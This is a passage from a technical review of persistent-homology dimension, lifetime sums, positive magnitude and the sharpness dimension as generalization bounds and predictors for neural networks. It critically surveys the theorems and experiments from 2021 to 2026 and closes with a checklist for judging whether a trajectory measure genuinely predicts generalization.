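Dupuis and colleagues removed the Lipschitz condition in 2023 by measuring the dimension with the loss-based distance. They require only a continuous, bounded loss. Two weight vectors in the same small ball then have similar training losses by definition, but nothing guarantees that their expected losses on new data are similar. To deal with this, they divide the trajectory into about $\sqrt{n}$ bands, each with nearly constant expected loss, and cover every band separately. For any $\varepsilon > 0$ and all $\delta$ below some threshold, they obtain, with probability at least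 $1 - \eta - \gamma$,

$$\sup_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \big(R(w) - \hat{R}(w)\big) \le \frac{B}{\sqrt{n}-1} + \delta + B\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\Big((d_S + \varepsilon)\log\tfrac{2}{\delta} + \log\tfrac{\sqrt{n}}{\eta} + I_{n,\delta}\Big)}$$

Here $d_S$ is the box dimension under the loss-based distance, and $I_{n,\delta}$ is the largest total mutual information between the data and the centres in any one band.

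The constant $L$ no longer appears, but the information term is harder to interpret than before because the centres now depend on the data through both the trajectory and the distance. The threshold for $\delta$ is also unknown, so it is still unclear when the limit becomes accurate. Dupuis and colleagues offered a version of the bound with a simpler information term, but it needed an extra stability assumption and shrank only like $n^{-1/3}$. The 2024 paper with Viallard removed that assumption and restored the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$.

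### A real run is a finite set

A more basic difficulty is that the iterates of a real run have dimension 0, or 1 if one joins them with straight lines, as Şimşekli and colleagues do. With the constants used above, the proposition then gives 0.10 or 0.14 for almost every network. So if one applies the theorem literally to a real run, the dimension can't explain why one network generalizes better than another.

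One can defend the theory by applying the theorem to the idealised continuous process behind the iterates, but must then also argue that this process and the actual training run have similar generalization gaps. Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, instead accept the objection and drop the dimension from their bounds.

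Their approach works because the proof never needs the limit $\delta \to 0$. It needs the number of balls at one radius. The lower limit on the lifetime sum $E_\alpha$ from the proof by Kozma and colleagues implies that $\log N_\delta$ is at most roughly $\log E_\alpha + \alpha\log(1/\delta)$. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, Andreeva and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the largest value of $R(w) - \hat{R}(w)$ among the iterates is at most

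$$2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log E_\alpha + \alpha\log(8L\sqrt{n}/B)}{n}} + \frac{2B}{\sqrt{n}} + 3B\sqrt{\frac{I_\infty(S,\mathcal{W}) + \log(1/\gamma)}{2n}}$$

This result holds for every $n$, with no unknown threshold, and $E_\alpha$ can be computed from the saved iterates. It covers both the Euclidean distance and the loss-based distance, for which $L = 1$ automatically. Unlike the slope in Algorithm 1, $E_\alpha$ depends on the scale of the distances, so this theorem supports a different measurement from the one in the 2021 paper.

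Their second theorem uses positive magnitude, which is roughly the effective number of distinct points in a set. Each iterate $w$ gets a number $v(w)$, chosen so that for every $w$

$$\sum_{w'} e^{-L\lambda\,\rho(w,w')}\, v(w') = 1$$

where $\rho$ is the distance and $\lambda$ sets the scale. The sum of all the $v(w)$ is the magnitude. For two iterates at distance $r$ it equals $2/(1+e^{-L\lambda r})$, which rises from 1 when they coincide to 2 when they are far apart. Positive magnitude, written $\text{PMag}$, leaves out any negative $v(w)$. In the bound, the terms before the information term become

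$$\frac{2}{\lambda}\log \text{PMag} + \frac{\lambda B^2}{n}$$

and $\lambda = \sqrt{n}$ is a natural choice, because it balances the two.

Both theorems keep the total mutual information. For the Inception example, that term alone is at least 0.83, almost six times the actual gap. There is also a simpler bound for finite runs. With $K$ iterates one can apply Hoeffding's inequality to each of them and skip the balls entirely, which gives

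$$B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\gamma) + I_\infty(S,\mathcal{W})}{2n}}$$

For 5,000 iterates and $\gamma = 0.05$, this bound is always smaller than the lifetime-sum bound, because the information term in the lifetime-sum bound is multiplied by 3. The smaller bound is 0.011 when the mutual information is zero. The reason to use the lifetime sum is therefore that it differs between networks trained for the same number of steps, while $K$ doesn't. Experiments are needed to test whether those differences track the generalization gap.

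### Replacing mutual information by stability

Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, remove the information term, which they note can be infinite. They assume instead that the trajectory changes little when a few training examples change. If $J$ examples are replaced and training is repeated with the same random choices, then for any weight vector picked from the old trajectory, the new trajectory must contain one whose loss on any given example differs by at most $\sigma_n J$ on average over those choices. The stability parameter $\sigma_n$ should fall as $n$ grows, since each example then matters less.

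The proof swaps $J$ training examples for fresh ones. The trajectory is independent of the examples that the swap took out, so classical tools apply to them, and stability limits the cost of the swap. The expected worst gap is then at most

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Rad}_J(\mathcal{W})] + 2J\sigma_n$$

where $\text{Rad}_J$ is the Rademacher complexity on $J$ independent examples, which typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{J}$. A larger $J$ reduces the complexity term and increases the stability term. The two balance when $J$ is about $\sigma_n^{-2/3}$, and both are then of order $\sigma_n^{1/3}$. From this, Tuci and colleagues derive versions with the box dimension, the lifetime sum and positive magnitude.

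If $\sigma_n$ falls like $1/n$, the bound falls like $n^{-1/3}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$. At $n = 50{,}000$, $n^{-1/3}$ is about six times $n^{-1/2}$. The result also holds only on average over training sets, so it gives no high-probability guarantee for a particular run. The geometric versions still require a Lipschitz condition on the trajectory, and they don't cover the loss-based distance.

Stability is provable in some cases, but the result can be weak. For smooth convex losses with bounded slope, the proven value of $\sigma_n$ is of order $T^2/n$ after $T$ steps. Up to constants, this is 500 for 5,000 steps and 50,000 examples. Tuci and colleagues therefore estimated $\sigma_n$ experimentally. They replaced 50 training examples, retrained, and compared losses on 500 held-out examples, with five random seeds per setting.

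For a vision transformer (an image classifier that processes an image as a sequence of patches) fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the estimated bounds were 68 to 105%, while the actual worst gaps were 6 to 13%. For GraphSAGE, a network that works on graphs, the bounds were 48 to 76% on handwritten digits converted to graphs, while the gaps were about 5%. Six of the eight bounds were below 100%, so they exclude some outcomes. A bound can't be shown to do this if its information term is unknown.

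These figures are probably too low, because the stability assumption covers every possible example and the estimate used only 500. They also don't test the role of geometry, because the calculation included neither the PH dimension nor the lifetime sum. Tuci and colleagues instead bounded the Rademacher complexity by the number of iterations, to avoid estimating Lipschitz constants.

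## How well the dimension predicts test performance

Even when a bound is too loose to guarantee anything, a quantity in it can still correctly rank networks by how well they generalize. Only experiments can show whether the PH dimension does this.

### The 2021 experiments

Birdal and colleagues trained fully connected networks with five and seven layers, a nine-layer convolutional network, and AlexNet on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They varied the batch size and the learning rate (from 0.001 to 0.1), trained to convergence, and used Algorithm 1 to estimate the dimension from the late iterates. In their plots, runs with a lower dimension tend to have higher test accuracy and, for AlexNet, a smaller generalization gap. The AlexNet pattern also appears with Adam and RMSProp, two optimizers that adapt the step size for each weight.

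Birdal et al. give correlation coefficients only for AlexNet trained with SGD on CIFAR-100. The Kendall coefficient is the share of pairs of runs that two quantities put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite order. Between the dimension and the generalization gap, it was 0.933 at batch size 64, 0.357 at 100 and 0.733 at 128. A value of 0.357 means the dimension ordered about 68% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Each value probably comes from only a few runs. For example, 0.733 is 11/15, which six runs would give if two of their 15 pairs were in the wrong order.

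The average p-value over the batch sizes was 0.0157. Doubling it gives 0.031, which, unlike the average itself, is a valid p-value for the hypothesis that dimension and generalization gap are unrelated at every batch size. Some relationship is therefore likely.

The correlation between the dimension and the generalization gap may not be causal. At a fixed batch size, these runs differ mainly in their learning rate, which may be a confounder. If a higher learning rate lowers both the dimension and the gap, the two will correlate even if changing the dimension in some other way would not affect the gap. This matters if the dimension is supposed to explain why networks generalize, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to choose a learning rate without test data.

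### Using the dimension as a training penalty

A more direct test is to change the dimension and see what happens. Birdal and colleagues added it to the training loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\,\dim_{\text{PH}}(\mathcal{W}_{\text{recent}})$$

Here $\mathcal{W}_{\text{recent}}$ is a sliding window of iterates, for example the latest 50, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The earlier iterates are fixed, so the penalty's gradient acts only on the current weights. This gradient exists because the fitted slope depends smoothly on the link lengths, which depend smoothly on the current weights except where the minimum spanning tree switches links.

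They tried the penalty on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, with CIFAR-10, $\lambda = 1$, a batch size of 128 and ten trials. The estimated dimension fell at every learning rate:

| Learning rate | Without penalty | With penalty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.21 | 3.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.0025 | 3.35 | 3.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.005 | 3.54 | 3.30 | 0.24 |
| 0.0075 | 3.67 | 3.43 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 4.20 | 3.75 | 0.45 |

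Test accuracy rose too, and the difference was significant at every rate except 0.01, where the dimension fell most. (The supplement's text gives the range of rates as 0.01 to 0.1, but its table lists the values above.) The gains were largest where the network did badly without the penalty.

The penalty can help a poorly trained small network, but the lower dimension may not be the reason. The penalty moves the current weights along the links that join them to recent iterates, which could act much like a change in step size. The experiment had no control that applied a similar force without targeting the dimension.

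### The 2024 re-examination

Tan and colleagues repeated the larger experiment that Dupuis and colleagues ran in 2023. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST and the California housing regression task, and AlexNet on CIFAR-10. Each set-up used six learning rates and six batch sizes, with ten random seeds per combination for the fully connected networks and one for AlexNet. They trained the classifiers to 100% training accuracy, then collected iterates over 5,000 more steps. For regression, the generalization gap is the difference between training and test loss instead of accuracy.

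The table gives Spearman's coefficient, another rank correlation from −1 to 1, between the gap and each of four quantities. The norm is the length of the final weight vector.

| Network and data | PH dimension, Euclidean | PH dimension, loss-based | Norm | Learning rate / batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, housing | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 7 layers, housing | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
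| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

The correlation reported in 2021 is therefore real, at least with the Euclidean distance. But in the classification tasks, the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which is known before training starts, correlates more strongly with the generalization gap than the dimension does. The coefficients also imply that the dimension falls as this ratio rises, whereas in the LeNet-5 runs it rose with the learning rate. The loss-based dimension does not correlate positively with the gap on AlexNet because several runs with high learning rates have very high dimensions. Dupuis and colleagues had found a positive correlation there, and Tan and colleagues could not explain the difference.

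The granulated Kendall coefficient is a common remedy for confounding. It compares only runs that differ in a single training setting, then averages the results, so batch size doesn't distort a comparison between learning rates. But it can't show that the dimension matters beyond the learning rate, because the learning rate itself varies in that comparison.

Tan and colleagues used partial correlation to control for the learning rate. For each batch size, they regressed the dimension and the gap separately on the learning rate, then correlated the residuals. They used a permutation test to check whether this correlation differed from zero.

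For the five-layer network on MNIST, the Euclidean dimension had a significant correlation only at batch size 32 (0.63). For the seven-layer network, its partial correlation fell from 0.81 at batch size 32 to 0.19 at 256, which was not significant. The loss-based dimension did better. With seven layers, its partial correlation ranged from 0.82 down to 0.30 and was significant at all six batch sizes.

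On California housing, 12 of the 24 partial Spearman correlations were significant after controlling for the learning rate, but ten of those were negative, down to −0.82. A higher dimension there usually goes with a smaller gap, the opposite of what the theory suggests. Tan and colleagues think the loss-based dimension may be the better measure because the learning rate explains fewer of its correlations. That is reasonable for MNIST, but most of the correlations that remain significant on housing have the wrong sign.

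**Conditional independence.** A stricter test compares only runs with the same batch size and learning rate, which differ in nothing but their random seed. If $X$ is the dimension, $Y$ the gap and $Z$ the learning rate, the conditional mutual information is

$$I(X;Y\mid Z) = \sum_z p(z) \sum_{x,y} p(x,y\mid z)\,\log\frac{p(x,y\mid z)}{p(x\mid z)\,p(y\mid z)}$$

This measure is zero exactly when the dimension and the gap are independent at every learning rate. Tan and colleagues shuffled the values among runs with identical settings to find out how large it gets by chance.

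The tests rejected independence at the 5% level in 4 of 24 cases on MNIST and 20 of 24 on housing. Each shuffle involved groups of only ten runs, so the test could easily miss a moderate relationship, and the MNIST result doesn't prove independence. The housing result doesn't favour the theory, because this measure has no sign and the partial correlations there were mostly negative. Neither result establishes a cause, since a random seed can affect the dimension and the gap separately.

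### Changing the gap by other means

Two further experiments kept the learning rate and batch size fixed, so neither could confound the results. In the first, Tan and colleagues trained networks until they fit random labels, then trained them on the true labels, starting from the resulting weights. Such networks fit the training set but generalize worse than those with an ordinary random start, so if the dimension is a useful measure, it should be higher for them.

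For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, both versions of the PH dimension were higher for the networks with the larger generalization gap. For the five-layer network on MNIST and a smaller convolutional network on CIFAR-10, both were lower for the networks with the larger gap. Someone who chose the starting point with the lower dimension would have picked the worse one in two of these three set-ups.

The other experiment varied the width of a convolutional network on CIFAR-100, with three seeds per width. As width increased, test accuracy rose, fell and rose again, a pattern known as double descent, while the generalization gap changed in only one direction. The Euclidean dimension also showed double descent, following test accuracy, and the loss-based dimension was unstable. Neither dimension tracked the gap. Test accuracy and the gap are interchangeable only when all networks have the same training accuracy,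 and here some widths never reached 100%. This is also a reason for caution about the 2021 plots that show only test accuracy.

Tan and colleagues found no pattern in when the dimension fails, but offer two conjectures. One is that real training violates the technical assumptions of the theorems. The other is that the mutual information between data and trajectory dominates the bound, as the Inception example suggested. The minimum mutual information calculated in that example grows as test accuracy falls, so it is larger for the networks that started from random labels. Their larger gaps are therefore compatible with the theorem whatever their dimension.

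### Transformers and graph networks

Andreeva and colleagues tested the PH dimension on larger models, alongside the lifetime sum and positive magnitude from their own bounds. They used three vision transformers (ViT, CaiT and Swin) and two graph networks (GraphSage and GatedGCN), with MNIST digits converted to graphs for the graph networks. Starting from weights with about 100% training accuracy, they ran 5,000 further steps, mostly with Adam, for each of 36 combinations of learning rate and batch size. They measured the generalization gap as final training accuracy minus the lowest test accuracy during those steps, which is closer to the worst-case gap in the theorems.

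The table shows granulated Kendall coefficients for the Euclidean distance, with $\alpha = 1$ for the lifetime sum.

| Network and data | PH dimension, learning rate varies | PH dimension, batch size varies | PH dimension, average | Lifetime sum, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | −0.67 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.77 | −0.71 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| CaiT, CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | −0.31 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
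| CaiT, CIFAR-100 | 0.64 | −0.09 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Swin, CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | −0.57 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | 0.69 | −0.47 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| GraphSage, MNIST | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| GatedGCN, MNIST | −0.12 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.84 |

For every transformer, the PH dimension ranks runs fairly well when the learning rate varies but tends to rank them in reverse when the batch size varies. The ordinary Kendall coefficient doesn't show this difference because it combines both settings, so it can seem respectable overall, as with the value of 0.61 for ViT on CIFAR-10.

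Some of the weakness may come from the measurement. To save memory, Andreeva and colleagues randomly projected the transformers' weights onto fewer dimensions, which can change distances by up to 5%. The optimizer also matters, since the loss-based PH dimension had high granulated coefficients when they trained ViT with SGD instead of Adam.

The lifetime sum does better than the PH dimension in every row. With the loss-based distance, its coefficients are positive for both settings in all eight cases, and its averages range from 0.40 to 0.81. Andreeva and colleagues conclude that topological measures are robust proxies for generalization, contrary to earlier criticism. Their tables support this conclusion much more for the lifetime sum than for the PH dimension.

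Even the lifetime sum may be related to test accuracy simply because both depend on how far a run moves. Each run for a given model starts from the same trained weights. The further a run moves from them, the longer its minimum spanning tree tends to be, and the more likely its test accuracy is to drop. Unlike the PH dimension, the lifetime sum depends on the overall scale of the path. The tables don't compare it with the total distance travelled, so they don't show whether it predicts test accuracy better than distance alone.

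### The sharpness dimension

*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, including Birdal and Şimşekli, 2026) replaces the PH dimension with one that can be computed without a saved trajectory.

In a direction where the loss has curvature $a$, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance between two nearby weight vectors by $|1 - \eta a|$. The vectors move apart if $a$ is above $2/\eta$ or below zero. In practice, the largest curvature often stays near $2/\eta$ while the loss keeps falling, a regime known as the edge of stability. The weights can then keep moving within a bounded set, called an attractor, instead of settling at a point.

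Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the logarithms of the stretching factors in the different directions, each taken at its largest value on the attractor and averaged over the randomness of training. Let $j$ be the largest number for which $\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_j$ is not negative. If $j$ is at least 1 and smaller than the number of weights, the sharpness dimension is

$$\dim_{\text{S}} = j + \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_j}{|\lambda_{j+1}|}$$

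For example, if the values are 0.3, −0.1 and −0.5, the running sums are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.3, so $j = 2$ and the dimension is $2 + 0.2/0.5 = 2.4$. Small areas on the attractor can grow under these updates, but small volumes shrink.

Under several regularity conditions, Tuci and colleagues prove that the sharpness dimension is an upper limit on the attractor's box dimension. A generalization bound needs such a limit, and Algorithm 1 does not provide one. However, their main bound still contains the mutual information, and the sharpness dimension is guaranteed only to be below the number of weights. In practice, they also estimate it from the curvatures near a single weight vector, not from the largest values over the attractor, so the estimate may not be an upper limit.

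Their experiments give a mixed picture of the PH dimension:

- **A three-layer network with 12,960 weights on MNIST.** Neither the Euclidean nor the loss-based PH dimension captured the gap across 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The lifetime sum had a weak positive correlation, and the sharpness dimension had the strongest.
- **A five-layer network with 278,800 weights on MNIST.** The PH dimension of the last 5,000 training steps had the best average granulated Kendall coefficient, with an approximate sharpness dimension close behind. The latter had the best ordinary Kendall coefficient, which is the one more exposed to confounding.
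- **GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, trained on text from Wikipedia.** The PH dimension was useful in some settings but uneven across optimizers. Smoothed estimates of the sharpness dimension had the most consistent positive correlations.

On GPT-2, the sharpness dimension's advantage over classical sharpness (the largest curvature) was clearest with AdamW, a variant of Adam. But the factor $|1-\eta a|$ describes plain gradient descent, and Tuci and colleagues leave adaptive optimizers such as AdamW to future work. The learning rate also appears in the formula, so the sharpness dimension probably varies with it. It needs the same tests against the learning rate that the PH dimension has had.

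### Checks to demand of a reported correlation

Anyone who claims that a trajectory measure predicts generalization should report the distance, the power $\alpha$, the stretch of training and the definition of the gap, since changing any of them can change the result. Beyond that, five checks separate a useful correlation from an accidental one:

1. Compare the measure with cheap alternatives: the learning rate, its ratio to the batch size, the norm of the weights and the distance travelled. A measure that takes hours to compute should predict something they don't.
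2. Give a separate coefficient for each training setting, with its sign. An average near zero can hide two strong relationships in opposite directions.
3. Repeat every setting with many random seeds and test the correlation among runs with identical settings. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with 80% probability takes about 85 runs in total, and more if the analysis has to estimate a separate average for each setting.
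4. Change the gap in a way that leaves the learning rate and batch size alone, for example through the starting weights, the width or the amount of training data.
5. If a penalty on the measure improves test accuracy, compare it with a penalty that disturbs training to a similar degree without targeting the measure.
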